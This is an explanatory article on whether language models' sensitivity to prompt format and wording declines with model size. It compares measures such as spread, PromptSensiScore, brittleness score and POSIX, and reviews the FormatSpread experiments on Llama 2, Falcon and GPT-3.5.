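# Does prompt sensitivity shrink as language models grow? Format and wording effects across model sizes

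## What is prompt sensitivity, and why would model size matter?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers or scores change when the prompt, the text a user gives the model, changes but its meaning does not. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it answers a question by continuing the prompt. Punctuation and spacing are part of the prompt, so they can change the answer, even though people who write prompts mostly treat them as decoration.

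*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. One of its tasks, task280 from a public collection called Super-NaturalInstructions, requires a model to decide whether the stereotype in a short passage concerns gender, profession, race or religion. With each item in the layout `passage:{} answer:{}`, where the braces mark the places for text and a line break separates the two fields, accuracy was 0.043, far below the 0.25 or so expected from random guessing among four equally common answers. Removing the colons raised accuracy to 0.826.

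The table of these figures doesn't include the model's name, but the paper's opening illustration uses the same task with Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. The figures also depend on how the answers are marked. Here the researchers checked which of the permitted answers the model gave the highest probability. When they instead checked whether the model's text began with the right answer, the order reversed, and the score was 0.612 with colons and 0.332 without. So colons don't always lower the score on this task, but removing them changed it by at least 28 percentage points under either marking method.

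The founding studies conflict on whether prompt sensitivity weakens in larger models. The abstract of *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that larger models are more robust. But Sclar and colleagues, who introduced a measuring tool called FormatSpread, state in their abstract that sensitivity remains as model size increases, and the abstract of *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) states that a higher parameter count does not necessarily reduce it.

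Both positions still appeared in the literature in 2026. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) repeats ProSA's conclusion in its review of earlier research, while Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), states that the instability does not vanish with scale. Both statements summarise older experiments, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024, so they add no new evidence.

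### Models, sizes and prompts

A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Many model names include this number. For example, Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion parameters and Llama-2-70B has about 70 billion. Developers often release several sizes together as a family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, often with "chat" or "instruct" in its name, is a base model trained further to follow requests. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question. These examples normally share the question's layout, so changing the format changes them too.

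Tuning and worked examples each affect sensitivity, separately from model size. Zhuo et al. and Chatterjee et al. disagree about size, but they agree that even one worked example usually makes a model less sensitive. Comparisons between small and large models therefore need to give both the same number of examples.

### Format, wording and spelling

A format change alters only a prompt's layout, meaning its separators, spacing, letter case or option labels. Sclar and colleagues defined it strictly, using a small grammar that builds prompts from field names, separators and slots for text. Two formats are equivalent only if they have the same fields in the same arrangement, with the same names apart from letter case. Colons can become dashes or line breaks, and options A and B can become I and II. When the option labels change, the program also rewrites the instruction to match. Sclar and colleagues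 acknowledge that people seldom write some of the resulting formats, such as those with a double colon after a field name.

A wording change rephrases an instruction or question but keeps its intent. Chatterjee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write 20 paraphrases of every prompt. For example, one paraphrase of "Describe the best way to store fresh berries" asked for details of "the optimal way to keep fresh berries fresh for longer". Separately, they used a program to make spelling changes by inserting, dropping, swapping or replacing letters in up to eight places in a question.

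A model can be sensitive to one kind of prompt change and not to another, so a study of how models respond to colons is weak evidence of how they respond to paraphrase. Chatterjee and colleagues found that layout mattered most in multiple-choice questions and that rewording usually mattered most when the model had to write a free answer.

Many studies mix rephrasings with changes that add instructions. The twelve prompts that Zhuo and colleagues wrote for each of their main test sets include bare questions, polite requests, prompts that give the model a role ("You are a very helpful AI assistant") and prompts that end by asking for a reply of A, B, C or D. The last kind adds an instruction about the form of the answer, so some of the variation measured with such a set may be a reasonable response to better instructions.

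When a change to the prompt alters the task, the model should give a different answer. To avoid such changes, Chatterjee and colleagues varied only the layout of prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Some of its tasks consist of logical expressions or strings of brackets, where a single wrong character can change the correct answer, and numerical expressions often have no paraphrase.

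In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. They had a language model judge 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and type of change, and three experts labelled further samples for the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the prompt kept all the crucial information.

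This test works well for questions with one right answer, but it is permissive, since added personas and emotional phrases pass it even though they change what the prompt says. Open questions have no fixed answer to check against, and paraphrases can drift from the original meaning. For example, one of the POSIX paraphrases turns "How much do you know about Buddhism?" into a question about whether the model is familiar with Buddhist principles, which "yes" would fully answer.

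### Why size might help, and why it might not

Romanou and colleagues write that people commonly respond to evidence of prompt sensitivity by assuming that scale will fix it. They say this assumption is weakly tested, because most studies have used smaller open-weight models, and the few that included leading commercial systems tried only a narrow range of prompt changes or a single benchmark.

It is reasonable to expect larger models to be less sensitive to prompt format, because they have often learned from more text, and more varied text. A model trained on similar questions written with colons, with dashes, under headings and with no punctuation has had the chance to learn that the answer does not depend on the formatting. Where all the models in a family are trained on the same text, the argument has to rest on the larger model's greater capacity to learn from it.

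Model size may also matter because it could affect how confident a model is in its answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer. When there are two options, a new prompt layout that shifts the probabilities by 0.05 won't change the answer if the model gave its preferred option 0.95, but it can if the model gave that option 0.52. If larger models know more, fewer of their answers should have probabilities this close to 0.5.

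Zhuo and colleagues found part of this pattern. Each of three models gave its answers the highest probability on the questions where those answers varied least across prompts. Because this compares questions within a model, it does not show that a larger model is more confident than a smaller one, and the researchers warn that their confidence figures are not comparable across models.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that models also learn formatting habits. In ordinary text, layout helps predict what comes next. A list tends to continue as a list, and a form with labelled fields tends to contain short entries. A model trained to predict text learns these patterns along with grammar and facts, and a larger model can learn more of them.

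Some direct evidence suggests that training affects sensitivity to format even when model size stays fixed. Chatterjee and colleagues took the base version of Llama-2-7B and trained it further on FLAN, a collection of instructions that contains many multiple-choice questions in many different templates. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Higher values on their index mean more sensitivity. The model's score for template changes fell from 1.12 to 0.229, while its score for paraphrases hardly changed (0.160 to 0.163) and its score for spelling errors rose from 0.083 to 0.113. The researchers suggest that the variety of templates in FLAN explains the improvement. That remains a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the model becoming less sensitive only to template changes.

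If that is right, the range of prompts in the training data may matter more than the number of parameters. Sadrieh's thesis cites earlier research consistent with this, which found that instruction-tuned models still do worse on valid phrasings that their training did not include. Training on several phrasings of each instruction is a common remedy, but the phrasings conflict. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings called for changes in opposite directions.

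Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, add a possible cause inside the model. In the models they examined, the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning moved further apart during processing, not closer together as one might expect. This is a reason why larger models might not be less sensitive to prompts, but the finding doesn't test the effect of size, since none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

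### What depends on the answer

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to report progress, usually pose each question in one fixed form. If sensitivity fades with size, a single score is a fair estimate for a large model, and the warnings of 2023 and 2024 apply mainly to small or old models. If it does not fade, scores should be reported with a range, as Sclar and colleagues recommend. *The Wording Effect* (2026) concludes that one phrasing gives no stable estimate of what a model can do. It reports that, across eight models and three benchmarks, accuracy under different valid phrasings of the same problems spanned 74.7 percentage points on average, and that rephrasing more often turned correct answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

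Comparisons between models are less reliable than single scores, because a change of prompt affects some models more than others and can change their ranking. When Romanou and colleagues applied one type of change at a time to their benchmarks, the order of six open models changed in 63% of cases. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could make any of the models they ranked come first on MMLU by changing only the character that separated the worked examples. A two-point lead for a new model over an old one is therefore hard to interpret if it was measured on one prompt.

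Ordinary users do not see any of these scores. Someone who writes in a layout the model handles badly gets worse answers and has no way of knowing it. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that, of two models with equal benchmark results, the less sensitive one is preferable because people cannot be expected to find the best prompt every time. If size removed this sensitivity, users could pay for a larger model and write as they pleased. Otherwise, they will still need trial and error with prompts, whichever model they use.

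Prompt sensitivity matters less to a developer who builds a product around one fixed prompt. Sclar and colleagues accept that the developer can reasonably pick a format that works and keep it. They also found that a format that works well for one model may not work well for another, so the developer needs to check the format again whenever the model changes.

### Comparing models of one family

The ideal test of model size would change the parameter count and nothing else. A same-family comparison comes closest, because it uses models from one developer's series that differ mainly in parameter count. For example, Su and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B under the same changes of separator and found the larger model no steadier. The two models share a developer, a generation and a broadly similar design, which rules out many other explanations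 for a difference between them or the lack of one.

Unrelated models differ in training text, tuning and how they split text into units, and any of these differences could make one model less sensitive to prompt changes than another. Su and colleagues concentrated on open models because the companies behind commercial models may process a prompt in undisclosed ways before the model receives it, or route it to one of several models.

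Task280 shows how comparing unrelated models can mislead. Sclar and colleagues also searched 320 formats for the best and worst on this task. Accuracy ranged from 0.04 to 0.84 with Llama-2-70B and from 0.80 to 0.85 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This difference isn't good evidence that model size matters, because the two models had different developers and training, and the researchers scored them differently. They scored Llama by the option it gave the highest probability and GPT-3.5 by the text it wrote, because OpenAI did not give access to the full probabilities. On this same task, whether colons helped or hurt accuracy had already depended on which of those two scoring methods was used.

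Even a comparison within one model family isolates the effect of size only roughly. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same number of parameters but were trained differently. Romanou and colleagues measured each model's worst drop in accuracy, averaged over four categories of prompt change and six multiple-choice benchmarks. The older model lost 5.72 points and the newer one 4.23. When two models in a family differ in size, some of the difference in their prompt sensitivity may likewise come from differences in training.

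## How is prompt sensitivity measured, and can the measures disagree about size?

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by giving a model several versions of the same prompt and calculating how much the results change, but studies differ in which results they compare. Sclar et al. compare the model's accuracy on a whole test, Zhuo et al. and Romanou et al. check whether it gets each question right, and Chatterjee et al. compare the probabilities of its responses. A larger model can therefore be less sensitive than a smaller one by one measure and more sensitive by another, even on the same questions and prompts.

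Part of the reason is that a phrasing can help with some questions and hurt with others. Sadrieh tested four models from two families, each at two sizes, and found that one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation on individual questions came from the interaction between phrasing and question. A score for a whole test can hide this variation because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

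### The best score minus the worst

Spread is the simplest of the measures:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \, m(p_i, D) - \min_i \, m(p_i, D)$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the prompt formats, $D$ is the test set, and $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's score on $D$ with format $p_i$. The score can be any number that describes the output, but Sclar and colleagues mostly use accuracy. If a model gets 71% with its best format and 60% with its worst, the spread is 11 percentage points.

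The spread between the highest and lowest scores is easy to interpret, because it is how much a benchmark result could change with the choice of layout. But it leaves out every format between the two extremes. A model that scores 71% with nine formats and 60% with one has the same spread as a model whose scores are spaced evenly from 60% to 71%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) instead uses the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

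Spread can also be zero for a model whose answers change often. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right with prompt A. With prompt B, it gets 10 of those 50 wrong but gets 10 of the others right. Accuracy is 50% both times, so the spread and standard deviation of accuracy are both zero, even though 20 of the 100 answers changed between correct and wrong.

Such cancellation can make a weak model look steady. If a model guesses at random among four options, and its guesses change at random with every format, its accuracy on a long test will be close to 25% each time, so its spread will be close to zero. Yet for any two formats, it will answer about 37.5% of the questions correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. A larger model that has learned the task can lose more accuracy on a format it handles badly, so its spread may well be higher.

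### More formats, more spread

Spread, the gap between the best and worst scores, tends to grow as researchers try more formats, because an extra format can set a new best or worst score but can't narrow the gap.

Sclar and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B with 500 formats on each of 30 tasks, using 250 questions per task. The median standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 4 points. If accuracies followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, the expected spread between the best and worst formats would be about 12 points with 10 formats, 15 with 20 and 23 with 320, even though the model's sensitivity would be the same.

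Real accuracies need not follow a bell curve, but their spread also grows as more formats are tested. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks, so they call their 10-format results a lower bound. Their main comparisons used 10 formats, while a later search on Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5 used 320. Comparing a 10-format figure for a small model with a 320-format figure for a large one would probably make the large model look more sensitive even if the two were equally so.

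Running all 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread avoids most of this work by testing formats on small batches of questions. After each batch, it updates its estimate of that format's accuracy and chooses the next format at random, favouring those most likely to be the best. It uses half its answers to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 answers, it came within 1 point of the true spread of the sampled formats. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats came within 4 points.

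A shorter test also tends to show a larger spread between formats by chance. Suppose that switching between any two formats changes whether the model is right on 20% of the questions, that no format is better overall, and that each question varies independently. Ten formats would then show an average spread of about 6 points on a test of 250 questions and about 3 points on one of 1,000.

### Counting the answers that flip

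PromptSensiScore, or PSS, avoids the cancellation problem by comparing prompts one question at a time. Zhuo and colleagues first calculate a score for each question:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i) - Y(p_j)|}{C(|P|, 2)}$$

$P$ is the set of prompts for the question, $|P|$ is how many there are, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are two of them. $Y(p)$ is 1 if the model answers correctly with prompt $p$ and 0 if it doesn't. $C(|P|, 2)$ is the number of different pairs of prompts, so $S$ is the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. PSS is the average over all $N$ questions, where $S_q$ is the score of question $q$:

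$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} S_q$$

Twelve prompts make 66 pairs. If a model answers a question correctly with eleven of them and wrongly with one, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the question scores 0.17. With three wrong answers, 27 pairs disagree and the score is 0.41. PSS is 0.20 in the example with 100 questions, where the spread was zero.

PSS is the chance that, when two people ask the same question with different prompts from the set, one gets a correct answer and the other a wrong one. It doesn't tend to grow with the number of prompts, because it averages over pairs of prompts and doesn't depend on the extremes. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness, though they note that some uses, such as help with coding, may require greater robustness.

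When a question has no single right answer, $Y(p)$ is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a stronger model acting as judge. Any inconsistency in the judge's scoring adds to PSS. To put PSS values in context, Zhuo and colleagues calculated how much the quality of answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-Instruct differed on the same questions. On Arena Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests, the average difference was 0.275. Rewording the request changed the quality of a single model's answers by nearly as much, about 0.25 on average.

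For questions with a right answer, PSS depends only on correctness. A model that answers all twelve prompts incorrectly scores zero on that question, which counts as perfectly steady, whether it repeats one wrong answer or gives several different ones.

In one comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, on the programming benchmark HumanEval, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 79.78% with a PSS of 0.15, while Llama3-70B-Instruct averaged 70.83% with a PSS of 0.07. They found that Llama tended to fail the hard problems whatever the prompt, while GPT-4o often solved them with some prompts and not with others. Part of Llama's better PSS therefore came from consistently failing hard problems.

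High accuracy also limits how large PSS can be. With two prompts and an average accuracy of 95%, at most 10% of the questions can flip, because every flipped question contributes one wrong answer out of two. At 50% accuracy, all of them could flip. If larger models are more accurate, their PSS may fall for this reason alone.

### When accuracy is close to 100%

The brittleness score takes accuracy into account by dividing by the total variation in a model's results. It uses variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Romanou and colleagues record whether a model gets each question right under each prompt change, and split the variance of these results into two parts:

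$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

$Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In this formula $D$ stands for the question and $P$ for the prompt change, while $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance that arises because some questions are harder for the model than others. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance between prompts on the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score of a model $m$ is the prompt part as a share of the total:

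$$\Pi_m = \frac{\sum_b P_{mb}}{\sum_b V_{mb}}$$

$P_{mb}$ is the model's prompt variance on benchmark $b$, and $V_{mb}$ is its total variance there. A score of 0 means no answer flips. A score of 1 means all questions are equally hard for the model on average, and only the prompt determines which ones it gets right.

Total variance depends only on average accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong. If the average is $a$, the variance is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but only 0.0475 at 95%. This can turn an apparent improvement with size into a deterioration, as in this invented example with two prompts:

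| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 95% |
| Questions right with both prompts | 40% | 90% |
| Questions wrong with both prompts | 40% | 0% |
| Questions that flip | 20% | 10% |
| PSS | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Prompt variance | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Brittleness score | 0.20 | 0.53 |

A question that flips has a variance of 0.25 between the two prompts, and any other question has none. The small model's prompt variance is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the large model's is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. Prompt variance halves, as PSS does. But the large model's total variance is less than a fifth of the small model's, so the brittleness score rises from 0.20 to about 0.53.

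Both results are correct. The large model's answers depend on the prompt half as often as the small model's, which is good for its users. But all of its errors depend on the prompt, since it gets no question wrong with both prompts, while most of the small model's errors occur with both.

For a single benchmark, an exact formula connects the two measures. With $k$ prompts and average accuracy $a$,

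$$\Pi = \text{PSS} \times \frac{k-1}{2k \, a(1-a)}$$

If two models answer the same questions with the same prompts, PSS and the brittleness score can disagree about which model is more prompt-sensitive only because the models' accuracies differ.

The measures sometimes agree on which model is less sensitive to prompts. On HumanEval, Zhuo and colleagues found a PSS of 0.10 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, at 54.73% accuracy, and 0.07 for Llama3-70B-Instruct. Converting these figures gives brittleness scores of about 0.18 and 0.16. The larger model is less sensitive by both measures, but the difference is 30% by PSS and only about 16% by the brittleness score.

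In Brittlebench, the average worst-case drop in accuracy was twice as large for Llama-3.1-8B as for Llama-3.1-70B (11.45 points against 5.72), but prompt changes accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models, large and small. Romanou and colleagues also warn that when prompt changes account for a high share of the variance on a benchmark, the benchmark may be saturated. Once models have mostly mastered its content, prompt sensitivity makes up more of the remaining variation.

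The brittleness score also tends to rise with the number of prompts. If the two models in the table kept the same accuracy and PSS but were tested on twelve prompts instead of two, their scores would be about 0.37 and 0.96. Scores from studies that use different numbers of prompts are therefore not comparable.

To combine benchmarks, the formula adds up their variances before dividing, so benchmarks on which a model's accuracy is near 50% carry the most weight. A small model may be near 50% on easy benchmarks and a large model on hard ones, so their overall scores can mainly reflect different benchmarks.

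A model may answer the same prompt differently when asked twice, because many systems choose their words partly at random. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they can't separate this randomness from the effect of the prompt, and they describe their prompt variance as an upper bound. Zhuo and colleagues reduced this randomness on tests with right answers by having the models always choose the most probable next piece of text.

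### Changes in probability

A model can become much less sure of an answer and still give it. Spread, PSS and the brittleness score don't change in that case, but POSIX does. For a set of $N$ prompts with the same intent, Chatterjee and colleagues define a model's sensitivity as

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \log \Pr(y_j \mid x_i) - \log \Pr(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

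The model writes a response $y_j$ to each prompt $x_j$. $\Pr(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability it gave that response, and $\Pr(y_j \mid x_i)$ is the probability it gives the same response to a different prompt, $x_i$. The difference between their logarithms is zero if the two probabilities are equal, and the vertical bars take the absolute value, so increases and decreases count equally. The sum covers every pair of different prompts, in both directions. $L_j$ is the length of the response in tokens, which are words or parts of words. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over the sets of prompts in a dataset.

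Suppose a model gives the same one-token answer to two prompts, with a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.6 after the other. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 0.41, so the index is about 0.41. Spread and PSS are both zero because the answer doesn't change.

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that such a model is still sensitive. In practice, the user won't notice any difference if the system always gives the most probable answer, but if it picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of a different answer rises from 10% to 40%.

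The index can also be small when the answer changes. If a model gives option A of a two-option question a probability of 0.52 after one prompt and 0.48 after the other, its answer changes from A to B. The index is only 0.08, a fifth of its value in the case where the answer stayed the same.

POSIX can therefore also disagree with PSS about the effect of size. In an example using the two models in the table, each question has two options, and probabilities change only on the questions that flip. If the small model's flips are near ties like the one just described, its POSIX is about 0.016. If the large model is confident each time, and the probability of its first answer falls from 0.99 to 0.01, its POSIX is about 0.46. PSS halves from the small model to the large one, while POSIX rises almost thirtyfold. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a model whose answers rarely flip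 can still score badly on POSIX if it is very confident both before and after each flip.

POSIX doesn't use correct answers, so it works for open-ended requests and can distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Chatterjee and colleagues checked that the index rises when a model gives more distinct responses, when it divides its responses more evenly among them, and when the probability of an identical response varies more. The index falls when the responses are closer in meaning.

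Because the index doesn't use an answer key, it counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one like any other change. It can also rise when two responses have the same meaning but different wording, if each is likely after only one of the prompts.

Dividing by length makes long and short responses easier to compare, but it also makes the index less sensitive to a change in a single important word. If only the first token's probability changes, from 0.9 to 0.6, the index is 0.41 for a one-token response, 0.08 for five tokens and 0.014 for thirty. Chatterjee and colleagues had the models write five tokens for multiple-choice questions and thirty for open-ended requests, so a change in the first word of an open answer, such as from "Yes" to "No", may have little effect on the index.

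POSIX is also harder to compute than the other measures. A set with an original prompt and 20 variants requires 420 comparisons, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts. Researchers also need the probabilities of whole responses, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

Other researchers have checked newer measures against older ones. Liu and Chu use the change in the log probability of the correct answer, and the upper limit they derive for it correlates strongly with PSS. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proposes a measure of changes in how parts of the input combine to affect the output, and finds that it agrees well with how often a model gives identical predictions across prompts. These correlations are evidence that the measures have something in common, but the measures can still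 disagree about whether a particular small model is more sensitive than a particular large one, as the formula connecting PSS and the brittleness score shows.

### Comparing a small model with a large one

Any comparison across model sizes needs the same questions, prompts, number of worked examples and marking method. On task280, changing the marking method alone reversed the effect of colons.

Under those conditions, PSS is the most useful of the four measures for comparing model sizes, provided that researchers report average accuracy with it. A lower PSS means that fewer answers depend on the prompt. A larger model may have a lower PSS because it knows more of the answers, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the model is better at handling prompt changes.

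The brittleness score helps distinguish between these explanations. If it falls along with PSS, as in the HumanEval conversion for Llama 3, the drop in flips is larger than the change in total variance accounts for. If it rises while PSS falls, the larger model is more accurate and flips less often, but prompt changes cause a larger share of the remaining variation. The score is easiest to interpret when the two models have similar accuracy, and hardest when either model's accuracy is close to 100%.

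Spread is suitable for measuring how far a benchmark score could move, as long as both models are tested on the same number of formats and questions. When the number of formats differs, the standard deviation of accuracy is a better choice. Both measures can be low even when many answers change between formats, because the changes can cancel out in the accuracy score. A low value for a small model should therefore be checked against PSS before anyone concludes that the model is steady.

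POSIX values are most comparable between models in the same family that divide text into the same tokens and give responses of similar length. Under those conditions, a lower value for the larger model means that its probabilities change less when the prompt changes. POSIX does not measure how many answers change from right to wrong, so researchers still have to count those separately.

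## What did FormatSpread find between 7 and 70 billion parameters?

Sclar and colleagues found that prompt format had a large effect on accuracy at all three sizes of Llama 2 they tested (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), but they did not measure how much the effect changed from one size to the next. Their detailed spread figures for the 70-billion-parameter model come from a separate search over many more formats, so comparing them with the figures for the smaller models does not show whether the effect changes with size.

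### Generating equivalent formats

The basic part of the FormatSpread grammar is a field, such as `Passage: {}`:

$$B_1(d, s, f) = f(d)\; s\; \{\}$$

Here $d$ is the field's name ("Passage"), $s$ is the separator after it (a colon and a space), and $f$ sets the letter case of the name. Another rule joins fields with spacing between them, such as the two vertical bars in `Passage: {} || Answer: {}`. A third rule builds lists of options, setting the style of the labels (A, a, 1, I or i) and what surrounds them, as in (A), [A] or A.

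The program makes a new format from a task's original one by picking new values for everything except the field names and their arrangement. The researchers wrote the lists of permitted values by hand, based on human-written prompts, and checked that the grammar could reproduce the formats of more than 100 existing tasks.

Some rules help keep the new formats natural. If the original format has the same separator after every field name, the new one must too. If the fields share a line, no line break can come between a field's name and its text. Odd combinations still occur, such as a full stop followed directly by a semicolon. In a manual check of 10 formats across 20 tasks, the researchers found such oddities in fewer than 20% of cases, and they also saw large spreads with ordinary formats.

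### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues tested whether one could search for better formats by changing one detail at a time and keeping whatever helps. They built chains of three formats, each made from the one before by a single change. If small changes had smooth effects, accuracy would often rise twice or fall twice along a chain. It did so in about 33% of chains, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

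FormatSpread's search in small batches instead uses a method called Thompson sampling. For every format, the program keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that describes how likely each possible accuracy is, given the results so far. All formats start with the same curve:

$$\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \beta = 5, \qquad \alpha = \max\left(\frac{5x}{1-x},\ 1.1\right)$$

$x$ is the model's accuracy with the task's original format. If $x$ is 60%, $\alpha$ is 7.5 and the mean of the curve, $\alpha / (\alpha + \beta)$, is 0.6. The search therefore starts from the assumption that every format is about as accurate as the original.

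In each round, the program draws a random accuracy from every format's curve and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. Each right answer adds 1 to that format's $\alpha$, and each wrong answer adds 1 to its $\beta$. After 15 right answers out of 20, the values in the example would be 22.5 and 10, the average would rise to 0.69, and the curve would become narrower. Formats that do well get more tests, but a format with few tests still has a wide curve, so it can still get a high draw. For the second half of the search, the program keeps all its counts and tests the format with the lowest draw.

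For the largest models, the budget was 40,000 answers per task, an average of 125 for each of the 320 formats. The researchers estimate that a budget of this size gets within 2 points of the true spread even on a test of 2,500 questions. They also tried upper confidence bound, a common alternative to Thompson sampling that always tests the format with the highest plausible accuracy. It came only within 11 points of the true spread, even with 51,200 answers.

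### The main experiment

Sclar and colleagues selected 53 tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 1,600 tasks, each with written instructions. Nineteen of the selected tasks had multiple-choice questions, and 34 required sorting a text into categories. Each had at least 1,000 examples and no more than 20 possible answers.

Every prompt consisted of the task's instruction, one or five solved examples, and a new question. The researchers kept the examples and their order fixed for each task, so the choice of examples could not cause the variation between formats. They compared ten formats per task. According to the instructions for *FormatSpread*, the code that Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr released with the paper, a set of ten consists of the original format and nine generated ones, and every model receives the same set.

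The models were Llama 2 and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon-7B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The median spread across tasks, models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. One task in five had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting and at least 9 in every Falcon setting. The spread exceeded 70 points on several tasks, and it reached 76 with Llama-2-13B.

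Sclar and colleagues compare model sizes in two charts. One plots each task's spread with Llama-2-7B against its spread with Llama-2-13B, and the other does the same for the 7B and 70B models. They conclude that the spread is considerable regardless of model size. They don't report the average difference between sizes or how many tasks had a smaller spread with the larger model.

The 7B and 13B models make a fair comparison because they belong to one family and the researchers gave them the same formats, questions and examples and scored their answers in the same way. But 13B is less than twice the size of 7B, so even a steady decline in sensitivity with size might be hard to see. The 70B model is ten times the size of the 7B model, but the researchers ran it in a compressed form.

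The choice of tasks may also have affected the comparison. The researchers dropped any task on which Llama-2-7B scored zero when given one solved example. This was reasonable, since a model that always fails has no spread to measure. However, it excluded tasks that a 7B model cannot do at all but a 70B model can do with some formats, where the larger model would have had the larger spread.

Other types of task gave similar results. Spreads were high across models and numbers of examples on ten tasks that required a short written answer, such as adding two numbers or giving the second letter of a word. The researchers also tried 17 tasks that required a whole sentence, but only with Llama-2-7B, so those results don't show whether model size matters.

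Sensitivity to format persisted after instruction tuning and with more examples. Falcon-7B still had large spreads after tuning, and so did Llama 2 with five solved examples instead of one.

### The search over 320 formats

Sclar and colleagues used the FormatSpread search on two models that were expensive to run, Llama-2-70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each prompt included one solved example.

| Spread across 53 tasks | Llama-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
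|---|---|---|
| Median | 17.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Mean | 22.1 points | 11.0 points |
| Top quarter of tasks, at least | 29.2 points | 14.8 points |
| Largest | 87.6 points | 56.2 points |

With five solved examples, Llama-2-70B did no better on its most sensitive tasks. A quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 31.0 points, and the largest spread was 84.1.

Both models had their largest spread on task214, in which each question gives a title, four sentences and two choices. Accuracy ranged from 4% to 92% with Llama-2-70B and from 41% to 97% with GPT-3.5. Guessing would give about 50%, but with its worst format the 70B model chose the wrong option almost every time. It could evidently still tell the two options apart, so the format seems to have affected which one it gave as its answer rather than its ability to distinguish them.

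### Why these figures give no size trend

These figures do not show that sensitivity rises or falls with model size, even though the 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B is more than double the main experiment's median of 7.5 and higher than GPT-3.5's 6.4.

Much of the apparent increase comes from testing more formats. If accuracies follow a bell curve, going from 10 formats to 320 makes the expected spread about 1.9 times as large, so a median of 7.5 points would become about 14 even with the same model. Real accuracies don't follow the curve exactly, so the remaining 3 points are weak evidence of a difference between models. The 7.5-point median also includes Falcon, so it doesn't describe small Llama models alone.

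FormatSpread tested GPT-3.5 on the same number of formats as Llama-2-70B, but OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's parameter count. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions, while Llama-2-70B was a base model, and this difference alone could explain why GPT-3.5 was less sensitive to format.

The researchers also marked the models differently, as they did on task280, using option ranking (the most probable option) for Llama and prefix matching (the start of the model's text) for GPT-3.5. In their tests of Llama and Falcon, prefix matching produced larger spreads, with medians of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. GPT-3.5 had the smaller median spread even with prefix matching, so the difference in marking probably didn't create its advantage and may have made it look smaller.

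Prefix matching gives larger spreads partly because some formats lead a model to continue the text in a way that matches none of the options. This counts as an error even if the model would have ranked the right option first. Accuracy and the share of valid answers rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.76 in the Llama models and above 0.93 in the Falcon models. The researchers add that invalid answers are especially a problem for smaller models. A larger model may therefore have a smaller spread under prefix matching only because it is better at giving an answer in the expected form.

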